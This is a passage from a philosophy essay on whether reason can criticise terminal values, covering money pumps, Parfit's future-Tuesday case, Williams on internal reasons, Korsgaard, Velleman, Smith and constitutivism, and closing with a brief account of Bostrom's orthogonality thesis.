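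In *What's Special About Humeanism*, Hubin (1999) defends a Humean view but separates two claims that are easy to confuse. The first, "pure instrumentalism", is that anyone who has a reason to pursue an end has a reason to take the means to it. Hubin thinks nobody could sensibly deny this. The second is that reasons come, in the end, from what the agent wants or cares about. A person could accept the first claim and still hold that pain gives everyone a reason to want it to stop. The regress argument needs something like the second claim, which the first doesn't support.

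### What consistency can demand

People who think no single preference is irrational usually think some combinations are. John Broome calls them moderate Humeans in *Can a Humean be moderate?* (1993). An extreme Humean allows any set of preferences. A moderate one thinks that preferences about means should fit preferences about ends, and that preferences should be consistent. In particular, they should be *transitive*, so that someone who prefers A to B and B to C does not prefer C to A.

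Broome's example is Maurice, who prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, visiting Rome to mountaineering, and mountaineering to staying at home. Suppose Maurice has £100 and a free week at home, and will pay £10 to exchange any plan for one he prefers. A travel agent makes him three offers:

| Offer | Maurice gives up | Maurice gets | Money left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Home and £10 | Mountaineering | £90 |
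| 2 | Mountaineering and £10 | Rome | £80 |
| 3 | Rome and £10 | Home | £70 |

He is back where he started, £30 poorer, and his preferences would take him round again. Philosophers call this a money pump.

Maurice could protect himself if he foresaw all three offers and the trading ended as soon as he refused one. He would know that accepting the second offer would lead him to accept the third, leaving him at home with £70. He would rather go mountaineering with £90, so he would refuse the second offer. He would therefore make only the first trade, paying £10 for something he prefers.

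But foresight doesn't always protect Maurice. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, the philosopher Johan Gustafsson looks for cases in which people pay for what they could have kept for free, even though they know the whole set-up in advance. In one such case, the agent will offer Maurice a free exchange of home for Rome tomorrow and, if he refuses, a free exchange of home for mountaineering the day after. Or he can pay her £10 today to make no offers.

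Maurice reasons backwards from the last day, when he would choose mountaineering over home. Refusing Rome tomorrow would therefore mean ending up on a mountain. He prefers Rome to that, so he would accept Rome tomorrow. This means that if he doesn't pay today, he will end up in Rome. He prefers home to Rome, even at a cost of £10, so he pays. Yet he could have stayed at home for nothing by refusing both offers.

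Gustafsson concludes that transitivity is a requirement of rationality. Baumann (2022) disagrees, arguing in *Rational Intransitive Preferences* that rationality requires it only in some cases. Even if Gustafsson is right, the requirement rules out only the combination of Maurice's three preferences, and doesn't show which one is mistaken. He could make them transitive by reversing any one of them. All six ways of ranking three holidays without ties are consistent. Paul's preferences are also consistent if he always ranks cheaper eggs above more expensive ones and gives the hens no weight. So are those of someone who prefers the destruction of the world to a scratched finger, provided the rest of their ranking is consistent with that preference.

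### Maurice's excuse

Some circular choices look sensible. Mamou (2018), in *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory*, discusses an example from the economist Amartya Sen, in which a guest chooses between two pieces of fruit and the host gets the other. The guest takes a big apple rather than an orange, and an orange rather than a small apple. But when the choice is between the two apples, she takes the small one, because it would be rude to leave it for her host. She isn't confused, because taking the big apple and leaving an orange is a different option from taking the big apple and leaving a small one.

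Maurice can defend himself in the same way. He thinks it cowardly to stay at home when he could go mountaineering, but sees nothing cowardly in staying at home when he could go to Rome. He therefore has four options to rank, not three:

*home instead of Rome* > *Rome* > *mountaineering* > *home instead of mountaineering*

Maurice's preferences no longer form a circle. Even his payments in the first money pump now look less foolish. He might think it worth £30 to move from his lowest-ranked option, staying at home instead of mountaineering, to his highest-ranked, staying at home instead of going to Rome.

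Broome worries that anyone could use this defence. A man who prefers the first of three identical teacups to the second, the second to the third, and the third to the first can say that choosing the first over the second is different from choosing it over the third. If every such difference counts, transitivity rules out no pattern of choice. Broome sees two ways to prevent this. We can treat two options as the same unless it would be rational to prefer one to the other, or treat them as different but say that reason requires indifference between them. Either way, reason forbids certain preferences in themselves, which a Humean denies. Broome concludes that the moderate Humean "must either become extreme or cease to be a Humean".

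The philosopher James Dreier replied that we should ask Maurice whether he cares about the difference. If he simply hasn't noticed that his preferences go in a circle, or if cowardice means nothing to him, he is irrational after all. Dreier's test is whether Maurice prefers *home instead of Rome* to mountaineering. Maurice can have a view about this even though nobody could face that choice, because once mountaineering is available, staying at home means staying at home instead of mountaineering.

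Mamou doubts that this is the right test. Mauricette has the same circular preferences as Maurice, but for other reasons. She loves skiing and Rome, but going to Italy when she could have stayed at home makes her homesick. We have no reason to think she has the preference Dreier asks about, yet her choices seem as reasonable as Maurice's. Mamou still thinks moderate Humeans can survive Broome's argument, because decision theory assumes that a description of the options already includes everything the agent cares about, and doesn't determine which descriptions are legitimate.

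This defence seems fair as far as it goes. Transitivity still rules out circular preferences for people who don't care about any difference in the options from one choice to the next. But it doesn't rule them out for a man who sincerely cares which teacup he is turning down. If his preferences seem unreasonable, we must think that some differences aren't worth caring about, whatever a person happens to feel.

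### Indifference to future Tuesdays

Parfit thinks reason can criticise a terminal value, and he argues for this with an imaginary example. A man cares about his future pleasures and pains as most people do, except that he never cares about what will happen to him on a future Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over mild pain on any other day. He knows that the agony will be worse, that he will be the one to feel it, and that Tuesday is only a name on a calendar. When Tuesday comes, he will mind the pain as much as anyone. Parfit says that the man has no reason to prefer the agony just because it falls on a Tuesday, and that it is irrational to prefer the worse of two pains for no reason.

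Parfit thinks a desire can be odd without being irrational. He loves cold showers and other people hate them, and neither is making a mistake. He even defends Nagel's example of a person who, on a whim, wants there to be parsley on the moon. But he objects to patterns of concern that draw an arbitrary line. A man might care equally about everything that will happen to him in the next twelve months, and half as much about anything later. He would then choose three weeks of pain in thirteen months over two weeks in eleven, because half of three is less than two. Another man gives generously to flood victims who live within a mile of his home, and nothing to those a quarter of a mile further off.

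Street defends the man who is indifferent to pain on future Tuesdays. As Richard Chappell sets out her case in *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009), the man seems less clearly irrational once we imagine him in detail. If his preferences change at midnight, then on Monday he arranges an agonising operation that on Tuesday he will try desperately to cancel. He is then rather like two people at war, and part of what troubles us may be that one is mistreating the other. If his preferences stay the same all week, he doesn't mind the pain even while he feels it. On Tuesdays this second man, whom Street calls Indy, is like a monk who walks calmly over hot coals, and it is no longer obvious what he gets wrong by booking his operations for that day.

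Chappell replies that Indy differs from Parfit's man. If Indy were locked in a dungeon without a calendar, he could work out that it was Tuesday by noticing that pain had stopped bothering him. So he may prefer Tuesdays only because he suffers less on them, which is an ordinary preference. To find out, we could offer him a choice between moderate suffering on a Wednesday and intense suffering on a Tuesday, using a machine that makes him feel Tuesday's pain exactly as he would on any other day. If Indy chooses Wednesday, he was never really indifferent to suffering on Tuesdays. If he chooses Tuesday, Chappell thinks he looks as irrational as Parfit's man.

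Chappell is right that Indy doesn't settle the matter, but in the pure case we are left with an intuition, which most people share. A Humean can still answer that basic preferences never rest on reasons, so the man needs no reason to ignore Tuesdays, just as Parfit needs none to like cold showers. Parfit (1995) said in an interview that the fact that the agony is much worse is itself a reason not to prefer it. If so, the man is ignoring a reason he has whether or not he cares about it, and Humeans don't believe in reasons of that kind.

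The claim that timing can never matter is also hard to maintain. Parfit (1984), in *Rationality and Time*, imagines waking up in hospital with no memory of the day before. Either he had ten hours of agonising surgery yesterday, which the doctors have made him forget, or he will have one hour of it later today. He would be greatly relieved to learn that he had already had the ten hours, as would most people. Yet an hour of pain hurts just as much whether it is past or future. If this preference isn't irrational, then a preference can't be irrational merely because it depends on timing. Phillips, in *Why Future-Bias Isn't Rationally Evaluable*, argues that we can't assess preferences like Parfit's as rational or irrational at all.

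Parfit turns the same reasoning on people who look after only themselves. They might tell a man who keeps postponing his pains that a later pain will be no less painful when it comes. He can answer that someone else's pain is no less painful either. Since they give weight to who suffers a pain, they need another argument to show that he may not give weight to when it comes.

This may not help Ruth much. A hen's pain is no less painful for being a hen's, but Parfit allows that having no concern for others may be deplorable without being irrational. His clearest cases of irrationality involve what he calls a purely positional property, such as a date or a distance. Parfit could criticise Paul if he cared about hens in the next village but not those in the shed, but Paul cares about neither. If Paul is upset when his dog is in pain, Ruth can ask how a hen's pain is different. "Because it's a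 dog" may be a poor answer, but it isn't clearly as arbitrary as disregarding pain because it falls on a Tuesday.

### The coherent Caligula

Allan Gibbard imagined an "ideally coherent Caligula" whose only aim is to make other people suffer as much as possible. He ranks outcomes by how much suffering they contain for others, so his preferences must be transitive. He knows all the relevant facts and is good at finding means. He wants others to suffer no matter how far away they are or what day of the week it is. When he reflects on his aim, he approves of it.

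Street accepts that this man would have good reason to torture people, because she thinks a person's reasons must come from that person's own values, and his all favour torture. She stresses that he would have to be very unlike any actual human being. Real tyrants usually also want to be loved, or safe, or admired by people they respect, and their cruelty often makes these things harder to get. Street's view also doesn't require anyone else to put up with him, since the rest of us have excellent reasons to lock him up.

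Many philosophers think this consequence is enough to refute any theory that has it, because they are surer that Caligula has a reason to stop than they are of any general account of reasons. Parfit would say that wanting something worth avoiding is irrational, and that suffering is worth avoiding. This identifies a fault in Caligula, but only by adding a judgement about suffering to the demand for coherence. If we doubt that judgement, perhaps because of Street's Darwinian dilemma, the Caligula example gives us no new evidence for it. The example does show that coherence alone can't rule out even the worst terminal values.

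### Williams and the glass of petrol

A defender of Ruth could stop calling Paul irrational and say only that he has a *reason* to care about the hens. Bernard Williams tried to rule out this reply in *Internal and external reasons* by arguing that all reasons for action are internal, meaning that they depend on something in the agent's own motivations. An external reason would hold whatever those motivations were.

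On Williams's view, wanting to do something doesn't always give a person a reason to do it. In his example, a man who mistakes petrol for gin thinks he has a reason to drink it, but he has none, because his desire depends on a false belief. People can also have reasons they don't know about, because they are ignorant of some fact or of something in themselves.

Williams later said that a person has a reason to do something only if a sound deliberative route leads to it from their "subjective motivational set". Besides desires, this set can contain loyalties, projects, emotional habits and ways of evaluating things, none of which has to be selfish. Sound deliberation includes finding means to an end, but it can also involve seeing how to fit two aims into one life by pursuing them at different times, deciding which of two conflicting aims matters more, or working out what would make for an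 entertaining evening. It can also involve imagination, since a person who vividly pictures getting what they want may stop wanting it or come to want something new.

Williams illustrates external reasons with Owen Wingrave, a character in a Henry James story. Owen's family insist that he has a reason to join the army, because his male ancestors were all soldiers. Owen hates everything about military life, and nothing in him would lead by deliberation to his enlisting. Williams's argument that the family are wrong runs roughly as follows:

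1. If the family tradition is a reason for Owen to enlist, he must be able to enlist *for* that reason.
2. The tradition can't move him by itself, since it has been there all along. He would have to come to believe that it is a reason, and so acquire a new motivation.
3. For this to show that the reason was there already, he must acquire the motivation by deliberating correctly, and not because a stirring speech carried him away.
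4. But deliberation has to start from motivations he already has. If it could lead from those to enlisting, the reason would be internal.
5. So there is no external reason for Owen to enlist.

Williams would let Ruth call Paul cruel or selfish, or say that the world would be better if he cared. He would object only if she also said that Paul was missing a reason that any rational agent must acknowledge. Williams thinks this charge of irrationality is "bluff" unless she can show how Paul could reach that reason by deliberating from his existing motivations.

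Finlay (2009), in *The Obscurity of Internal Reasons*, finds this argument perplexingly weak on the usual interpretations and thinks readers have misunderstood it. Critics most often attack the third step. In *Might there be external reasons?*, first published in 1995, McDowell (2012) asks why a person must come to see a reason by deliberating. Someone with a bad upbringing may be unable to reason their way to a proper view of things and may need something more like a conversion, which could still lead them to see reasons that were already there. Wang Huaping develops this reply in *外在理由与伦理生活* (2024) ("External Reasons and Ethical Life"), arguing that conversion is a different psychological process from deliberation and can bring someone to recognise facts about value.

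People do change in this way. A man who has never cared about music may spend a winter with a friend who plays the cello and find that he now hears what she hears. But conversions can also make people care less. A year of working in the shed might make Paul care about the hens, or it might harden Ruth until she no longer did. McDowell can say that only one of them would then be seeing things as they are, but he needs something other than the conversion itself to establish which one.

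T. M. Scanlon, in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), objects to another part of Williams's case. Williams described a man who treats his wife badly and doesn't care. Williams was willing to call him inconsiderate, but not to say that he had a reason to treat her better. Scanlon replies that to be inconsiderate is to miss the force of certain reasons, such as the fact that a remark will hurt her. If this is a real failing, there must be reasons that the man fails to see. He need not be *irrational*, which Scanlon reserves for people who go against their own judgement about what they have reason to do. On this view, Ruth can say that Paul fails to see a reason without accusing him of incoherence.

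Scanlon is right that a person can overlook a reason without being irrational, just as someone can overlook evidence without contradicting themselves. So Williams was wrong to think that believers in external reasons must call the man irrational. But Williams could still say that calling him "inconsiderate" judges him by other people's standards, and that he falls short of them without overlooking anything, as a tone-deaf man can sing badly however hard he listens.

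### What favours the Humean view?

Hubin asks why so many people treat the Humean view as the default. The usual answer is that reasons ought to be able to move people, and desires do move people. But people sometimes fail to do even what their own aims require. So Humeans can claim only that people act on their reasons *insofar as they are rational*, and, as Korsgaard pointed out, every other theory can make the same claim.

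Hubin thinks Humeans do have an advantage, because nobody can dismiss their criticisms as resting on something they don't care about. Suppose Ruth tells Paul that he is irrational because his choices don't produce the most happiness for all animals. He can reply that he doesn't care about that. Now suppose a friend tells Paul that he is irrational to keep coming home late, because he wants to save his marriage and the lateness is ruining it. He can't give the same reply, because the criticism rests on something he wants. He may still fail to change his habits, since people aren't always moved by what they value, but then something has gone wrong by his own standards.

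In Hubin's view, many critics of Humeanism want to call people like Paul "irrational" because calling them "immoral" has had no effect. But "irrational" bothers people because it normally means that they are failing by their own standards. If philosophers redefine the word to cover indifference to hens, Paul can dismiss rationality as easily as he dismissed morality.

This is a good reason not to expect too much from the word, but a weaker reason to think that Paul has no reason to care. Someone who believes that the Earth is flat can dismiss astronomy, but that doesn't change the Earth's shape. Hubin claims to have found a feature that rival theories can't easily match, not to have refuted them. Piper, in *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I*, treats the same feature as a defect. Piper thinks a moral justification has to show that an action is right whatever anyone's ends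 are, and we can't show this if we can justify an action only by showing that it serves ends people already have.

Schroeder's *The Humean Theory of Reasons* gives a different argument for the view, which doesn't depend on what moves people. Ronnie loves dancing and Bradley can't stand it. If there will be dancing at a party tonight, that is a reason for Ronnie to go but not for Bradley, and the obvious explanation is that they want different things. Schroeder suggests that a theory which explains all reasons this way is worth having because we might otherwise need several accounts. But if a child has fallen into the pond outside the party, Ronnie and Bradley both seem to have a reason to pull her out, and it is less obvious that their desires explain it.

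### How people deliberate about ends

People don't usually treat their ends as fixed while they look for means. The American philosopher John Dewey argued in *Theory of Valuation* (1939) that we can't sensibly judge an end until we know what it will take to reach it. He illustrated this with a comic essay by Charles Lamb in which villagers discover roast pork when a house burns down with pigs inside it. They like the taste so much that they keep burning down houses to get more. Dewey thought they were foolish to value the pork in isolation, because getting it also meant losing a house.

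Considering the means to an aim can also help people see that they had misunderstood the aim itself. In one of Hubin's examples, a man longs for the respect of his estranged brother. A surgeon offers to forcibly operate on the brother's brain to make him feel that respect. The man recoils and realises that he only ever wanted respect he had earned.

In both stories, people criticise an end by appealing to something else they care about, such as having a roof or being worthy of respect. A villager who cared only about pork would have no reason to stop. Dewey would answer that no end is permanently safe from criticism, because we can question the value of houses tomorrow while taking something else for granted. He would be right, and people test their beliefs in the same way. But two people could revise their ends carefully by this method and still disagree as much as they did at the start.

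Other philosophers have looked at ends that are too vague to act on. Saint-Andre (2022), in *Means and Ends*, notes that the "means" Aristotle said people deliberate about are really "things toward the end", which can be parts of the end as well as instruments for reaching it. Aristotle's claim that people deliberate about means and not ends is therefore less like Hume's view than it sounds. David Wiggins built on this reading of Aristotle in the 1970s. Someone who wants to be a good father, for example, does most of his thinking about what being a good father would consist of, given his child and his job, rather than about how to achieve it.

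Henry Richardson developed the idea in *Practical Reasoning about Final Ends* (1994). Suppose a nurse values honesty and kindness, each for its own sake, and a frightened patient asks about his test results. If honesty means volunteering every fact, she can't be both honest and kind. She may decide that the honesty she cares about is never deceiving people about what they want to know, and let the patient's questions guide her. She has then replaced a vague terminal value with a more exact one, which is different from finding a means to honesty or just weighing it against kindness. Her reason for the change is that her values now fit together better.

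This is reasoning about ends by any ordinary standard, so the first premise of the regress argument is false. Richardson thinks such reasoning can reach any end, even the most basic, because we can always ask how well it fits with the others. But the nurse started from honesty and kindness, and if she had started from neither, the same method would have made some other set of values fit together. Similarly, Ruth might persuade Paul that being a decent man includes not paying for cruelty, but only if he already wants to be decent or has some similar aim that she can make more specific.

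According to Hills (2008), in *Why Prefer a System of Desires?*, Michael Smith accepts most of Williams's account but adds that rational deliberation includes making our desires systematically justifiable. Smith thinks that fully rational people would then want the same things, whatever desires they started with. Hills denies that rational deliberation has to include this. It is also unclear where this would lead. If Paul cares about his dog but not about hens, he could make his concerns more systematic either by extending them to the hens or by ceasing to care about the dog.

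In his essay "Choosing Ends", David Schmidtz describes a way of acquiring a terminal value that seems to rest on a reason. As a teenager, Kate doesn't know what she wants to do with her life, but she wants to do *something*. She decides that surgery would give her the kind of career she wants. Years later she pursues surgery for its own sake. Schmidtz calls her earlier goal a *maieutic* end, from the Greek for midwifery, because she achieved it by acquiring other ends. Surgery is a terminal value for Kate, but she had a reason to adopt it.

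Kate's case shows that we can ask whether a terminal value is a good one to have, and answer by looking at what having it does for a person's life. But the same question then arises about her wish for something to live for, which she didn't choose in the same way. She could say that she wants something to live for because it makes her life better, and that her life is better because she has surgery to live for. Her ends would then support one another, and it isn't clear that they need any other foundation.

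Hubin describes people in Kate's position differently. He suggests that when they "try on" a set of values, they are sometimes making themselves into people who hold those values, rather than working out means or discovering what they already want. If he is right, Kate didn't discover that surgery was worth devoting her life to, and she made no mistake by choosing it over law.

A wish for something to live for can also be met by very different aims, including the coherent Caligula's. Surgery met Kate's need, but chess, breeding racehorses, or running an egg farm might have met it too.

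## Does being a rational agent commit anyone to particular ends?

So far Ruth has had to hope that Paul already cares about something she can appeal to. Constitutivists look for something he can't help caring about. Paul compares prices, drives to the shop and buys eggs, so he is an agent, meaning someone who acts for reasons. If anyone who acts for reasons must have a certain end or be subject to a certain norm, then so must Paul, whatever else he wants.

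Constitutivists usually compare agency to a game. Someone who moves rooks diagonally whenever they feel like it isn't playing chess, even badly. But the rules of chess bind only people who have a reason to play, and anyone can give up chess. Ferrero (2009), in *Constitutivism and the Inescapability of Agency*, therefore divides the constitutivist's task into deriving norms from the nature of agency and showing that agency isn't optional in the way that chess is.

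### Kant's two kinds of imperative

The strategy goes back to Kant's *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), which distinguishes two kinds of command. A *hypothetical* imperative applies to people because of an end they have. For example, "If you want to catch the nine o'clock flight, you ought to leave now" doesn't apply to someone who isn't flying. A *categorical* imperative applies to people whatever they want. Kant would call "If you have made a promise, keep it" categorical even though it begins with "if", because the condition concerns what you have done, not what you want.

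Kant thought hypothetical imperatives were easy to explain. Willing an end is more than wishing for it, and people who will an end also will the means they know to be necessary, insofar as they are rational. Categorical imperatives are harder to explain, since their authority can't depend on an end the person happens to have. Kant reasoned that a law of this kind could require only that people act on principles they can will everyone to act on.

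Kant's best-known example is a man who borrows money and promises to repay it, knowing that he never will. If everyone in need did this, nobody would believe such promises, and the man could not get his loan. So he can't will that everyone follow his principle while using it himself. Kant also expressed the categorical imperative as a demand to treat humanity, in yourself and in anyone else, always as an end and never merely as a means. By "humanity" he meant the capacity to set ends for oneself through reason.

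Neither version helps Ruth much. Paul could still buy the cheapest eggs and ignore the hens if everyone else did the same. Kant argued that nobody can will a world in which people never help one another, because everyone may need help some day, but this gives Paul no reason to help hens, since he will never be in their position. Hens also lack humanity in Kant's sense. He thought cruelty to animals was wrong mainly because it makes people more callous towards each other.

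Kant tried more than once to show that the categorical imperative binds every rational agent. In the *Groundwork* he derived morality from freedom, and in the *Critique of Practical Reason* (1788) he derived freedom from morality. Korsgaard thinks that the later argument is closer to the truth, but that a mistake about hypothetical imperatives undermines both.

### Does taking the means require a norm for ends?

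Korsgaard argues in *The Normativity of Instrumental Reason* that followers of Hume can't consistently require people to take the means to their ends while making no demands about the ends themselves. In outline:

1. A requirement has to be something that a person could fail to meet.
2. If your end is just whatever you want most at the time, you can't fail to pursue it by refusing the means, because refusing shows that you wanted something else more.
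3. So if you are required to take the means to an end, you must be committed to that end in a way that can survive a stronger desire for something else.
4. You can be committed in this way only if there is some norm for adopting or keeping ends.
5. So nobody is required to take the means to their ends unless there is also a norm for having ends.

A man needs a course of injections to live past fifty but refuses them because he dreads needles. If his end is whatever he most wants today, then his end is to avoid the needle, and refusing is an effective means to it. We can say that he is failing to take the means to his end only if living past fifty is still his end and has some authority over his dread.

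A Humean can resist the second step. A depressed woman may want to see her friends more than she wants anything else and still not call them. Her desire fails to move her, like the wish for a Picasso in Smith's example. So people can fail to take the means to their ends even if those ends are only desires.

The fourth step is also open to doubt. Someone is inconsistent if they believe that all the hens are indoors and that Henrietta is a hen, but deny that Henrietta is indoors. We can say this without deciding whether they should have held the first two beliefs. The requirement to take the means might likewise be a demand for consistency, which a person can meet either by taking the means or by giving up the end. The man who dreads needles would then be at fault only if he went on intending to live past fifty while refusing what he knew he needed.

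It is still unclear where this demand gets its authority. Finlay (2009), in *Against all reason?*, reports the charge that Humeans aren't entitled even to the instrumental "ought", because they say that all reasons depend on desires, while the norm that we ought to take the means to our ends is supposed to hold whatever we desire. Humeans could respond by giving up the norm. On this view, having a reason to light a fire consists in wanting to be warm and being near the fire, and no further law requires people to act on such reasons.

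If Korsgaard's argument succeeds anyway, it shows that there must be some norm for ends, but that norm could be as modest as not abandoning a settled end without reconsidering it, which Paul could follow all his life without thinking about hens.

### From my humanity to anyone's

Korsgaard's other argument, which she developed in a series of essays on Kant and in *The Sources of Normativity* (1996), aims at a more substantial end. It runs roughly as follows:

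1. When I pursue an end, I treat it as worth pursuing.
2. My ends are worth pursuing only because I, or others like me, have chosen them.
3. So in pursuing my ends, I treat my own choice as able to make things worth pursuing.
4. So I must value myself as a being who can choose ends, which is to value my own humanity.
5. Other people have humanity in exactly the same sense.
6. So I must value humanity in anyone.

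Suppose Paul spends his Sundays building a model ship. The ship matters only because he chose to build it. On Korsgaard's view, he treats that choice as a reason to work on the ship, so he already treats himself as someone whose choices count. If he denied that they count, he would have no reason to do anything.

Critics object to several steps. Paul might say that he builds ships because they are beautiful, and that his choosing to build them adds nothing, just as Parfit thought that a book's wit makes it worth reading. The value would then be in the ship, not in him. Also, something can confer a status without having it, as when an unmarried registrar marries a couple. So even if Paul's choices make things valuable, we need a further argument to show that he is valuable.

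The main objection is to the move from the value of my own humanity to the value of anyone's. Each parent on a street may think that their own baby's crying gives them a reason to get out of bed. They can recognize that the other parents have the same kind of reason, and that their own baby isn't special when viewed impartially, and still consistently stay in bed when the baby next door cries. Similarly, Paul can agree that Ruth's humanity gives *her* reasons, as his does for him, but deny that hers gives him any.

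Korsgaard rejects this picture of reasons as private property. She draws on Wittgenstein's argument that no language could be essentially private, and claims that reasons are public in the same way as meanings. If a man is tormenting a stranger and the stranger asks, "How would you like it if someone did that to you?", she argues that the man can't hear this as mere noise. He understands the words, and in doing so he acknowledges that the stranger's objection is a reason for him to stop.

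The tormentor has to understand the objection, but he can understand a reason without sharing it. Two people bidding for the same table at an auction each understand why the other wants it, and neither takes this as a reason to stop bidding. Korsgaard needs to show that the tormentor's case is different, and it is hard to see how she could do this without assuming that other people's suffering already matters to him.

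The argument so far also leaves out the hens. In *Fellow Creatures* (2018), Korsgaard extends it to animals by changing its account of what we value in ourselves. Paul treats his meals and his comfort as worth having because they are good for *him*, a creature for whom things can go well or badly, and not only because a rational being chose them. Hens are such creatures too. This version better describes how most people think about their own pain. But Paul can still accept that things go badly for hens and ask why that matters to anyone except the hens.

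### Velleman: making sense to oneself

The American philosopher J. David Velleman starts from a more modest aim, doing what makes sense to oneself. He thinks this aim is constitutive of action, just as many philosophers think truth is the constitutive aim of belief. Someone who pictures winning the lottery without caring whether it is true is daydreaming, not believing.

In one of Velleman's examples, you are walking up Fifth Avenue and realise that you have no idea why, so you stop until you remember what you were going to do. He thinks you stop because you want to understand what you are doing, and that this desire is always in the background when people act. On his view, a reason for doing something is a consideration that would make doing it intelligible, given your wants, habits, feelings and view of yourself.

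According to Phil Clark, Velleman first explains how practical reason can be objective and then how it supports morality. The first part gives every agent the same aim, but the connection to morality is much looser. In *How We Get Along* (2009), Velleman argued that people who live together have to make sense to one another as well as to themselves, and that this tends to push them towards ways of life we would recognise as moral, without guaranteeing that they will adopt them.

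If Velleman is right, there is at least one end that Paul can't give up, which is understanding himself. But almost any other ends could serve it, including those of the coherent Caligula, who would find himself very easy to understand. A man who doesn't care what happens to hens can make sense of buying cheap eggs, but would be puzzled by his own behaviour if he suddenly broke into the shed to free them.

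### Smith: what an ideal agent would want

Michael Smith defended a largely Humean view of motivation in the 1980s. He has since gone further, and in *The Ethics of Agency* (2025) he claims to derive two moral principles from what it takes to be an ideal agent. Smith judges people by what makes a good agent, which need not be human, whereas Foot judged them by what makes a good human being.

He begins close to Williams. What people have reason to do is whatever they would want themselves to do if nobody could fault them by reasoned criticism. He then asks what an agent beyond such criticism would be like:

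1. An agent is a being that can find out what the world is like and satisfy its desires in it.
2. An ideal agent has these capacities to the greatest possible degree and exercises them *robustly*, so that it would not lose them if circumstances were slightly different.
3. Agents exist over time. If you could know things and get what you want tomorrow only because you happen not to want to deceive or sabotage yourself today, your capacities would be fragile.
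4. So an ideal agent must want, for its own sake, to have these capacities in future and not to interfere with their exercise.
5. Agents are vulnerable to other agents in the same way. Others could deceive or obstruct them, or fail to help them develop their capacities in the first place.
6. So ideal agents must live among other ideal agents, all of whom want everyone to have these capacities and want not to interfere with anyone's use of them.
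7. We have reason to do what our ideal counterparts would want us to do in our circumstances. So everyone has a reason to help and a reason not to interfere, whatever else they want.

Smith adds a third reason, to do whatever you like, which depends on your other desires. The three can conflict. A painter has a moral reason to help strangers, but if she gives up every weekend to do so, she may have little time to paint. Smith says the best option is the one whose mix of helping, not interfering and living as one chooses is most like the mix in a world where all agents are ideal. He accepts that this standard is vague and suggests that social rules may have to settle some cases.

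Smith's argument helps Ruth more than anything in Kant does. Only beings who can think of themselves as helping or interfering have these moral reasons, but they have them with regard to every agent, including many animals. A hen is an agent because she can find out where food is and go and get it, and a cage that stops her interferes with her agency. Severe pain also counts as interference, since an animal in agony may be unable to do anything. The argument gives less weight to milder pain. A dull ache that never stopped a hen from doing what she wanted would not interfere with her agency, although Ruth would still think it bad.

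Smith claims that Humeans contradict themselves, because they say an ideal agent could have any basic desires and yet define the ideal in a way that requires certain ones. But a Humean could drop the demand for robustness and call someone ideal if they know the facts and pursue their desires effectively as things actually are, even if they would have done worse with different desires or crueller neighbours.

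The step from oneself to others is also weaker than it looks. My capacities may be safer if other people want to help me, but it doesn't obviously follow that wanting to help them makes me a better agent. A kitchen knife stays sharp only if somebody sharpens it, but being able to sharpen other knives wouldn't make it a better knife. Smith could answer that an ideal agent needs ideal neighbours, and that the same desires must be part of the ideal for everyone. But that assumes that neighbours are ideal partly because they contribute to other people's agency, and not only to their own. Locked doors and a good police force might also protect an agent against interference in a wide range of circumstances, even if nobody cared about anyone else.

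### Why be an agent?

In 2006 David Enoch raised an objection that applies to every version of constitutivism. He imagined someone who hears that agents necessarily have a certain aim and replies, "Classify my bodily movements and indeed me as you like." This person is happy to be a *shmagent*, a being much like an agent but without that aim. Enoch directed the reply at Korsgaard's later view that to act is to make oneself into a unified person, but the shmagent could say the same to Velleman or Smith.

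Enoch argued that the norms of agency, like the rules of chess, bind only those who have a reason to take part, and that this reason can't come from the norms themselves.

Velleman and Ferrero reply that nobody can stand outside agency and ask for a reason to be an agent. Ferrero gives two grounds for treating agency as special. It covers more than any other activity, because playing chess, starting to play and deciding to stop are all things that agents do. It is also closed under reflection. You can consider whether chess is worth playing without playing it, but you can't consider whether agency is worthwhile without weighing reasons, which is what agents do. Even someone considering suicide is using their agency to decide whether to end it. A creature with no interest in reasons could exist, but if it made Enoch's speech, it would only be repeating the words without meaning them.

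Enoch answered that the shmagent could take part in agency half-heartedly and under protest. Even if you couldn't leave a game of chess, it wouldn't follow that you had a reason to try to checkmate your opponent. Likewise, being unable to stop being an agent may not give you a reason to pursue the aims of agency.

Ferrero objects that we have no idea what such a protest would amount to. Someone forced to play chess at gunpoint can merely go through the motions, moving the pieces correctly while caring only about survival. But going through the motions is itself a way of acting for reasons, so no one could pretend to be an agent without being one.

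This is a good reply to someone who claims to be outside agency, but it leaves the question unanswered. In a later paper, Enoch stressed that it doesn't matter who asks. An ordinary agent can wonder whether the aims she can't help having are worth having, just as someone who can't help wanting revenge may wonder whether revenge is worth wanting. Ferrero accepts that constitutivists may disarm a sceptic of this kind without refuting them, but thinks that is a reasonable result. Leffler (2019), in *Rationality, Shmationality*, thinks the objection still stands. He agrees that it would be self-defeating for agents to try to become shmagents, but says this ignores shmagents who are already outside agency and considering whether to become agents.

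Paakkunainen (2018) offers another reply in *Doing Away with the “Shmagency” Objection to Constitutivism*, and denies that there has to be a reason to be an agent. Agency might give agents reasons to act even without one. This reply has some force, because every account of reasons has to leave something unexplained, and Enoch's own view includes truths about reasons that nothing else explains. But a constitutivist can't leave just anything unexplained. Being a burglar also comes with an aim, and being a burglar doesn't give someone a reason to steal.

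Paul has a simpler answer than the shmagent, who asks why he should be an agent. Paul is already an agent, and he gives the hens no weight. If a norm is so basic that nobody can act without it, Paul must be following it when he buys his eggs. If it is a standard that agents can fall short of, like Smith's, Paul can act without meeting it and ask why he should want to be an *ideal* agent. Ferrero's defence doesn't help, because he argues only that agency is inescapable and leaves it to others to derive particular norms from it.

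### Could any intelligence have any goal?

Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, defends nearly the opposite of constitutivism. His *orthogonality thesis* is that, with few exceptions, a mind could have any final goal however intelligent or unintelligent it was. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. A brilliant artificial mind might want only to count the grains of sand on a beach. In *Arguing orthogonality, published form*, Stuart Armstrong defends a narrower version, that if humans can build minds as intelligent as their own, they can give those minds an extremely wide range of goals.

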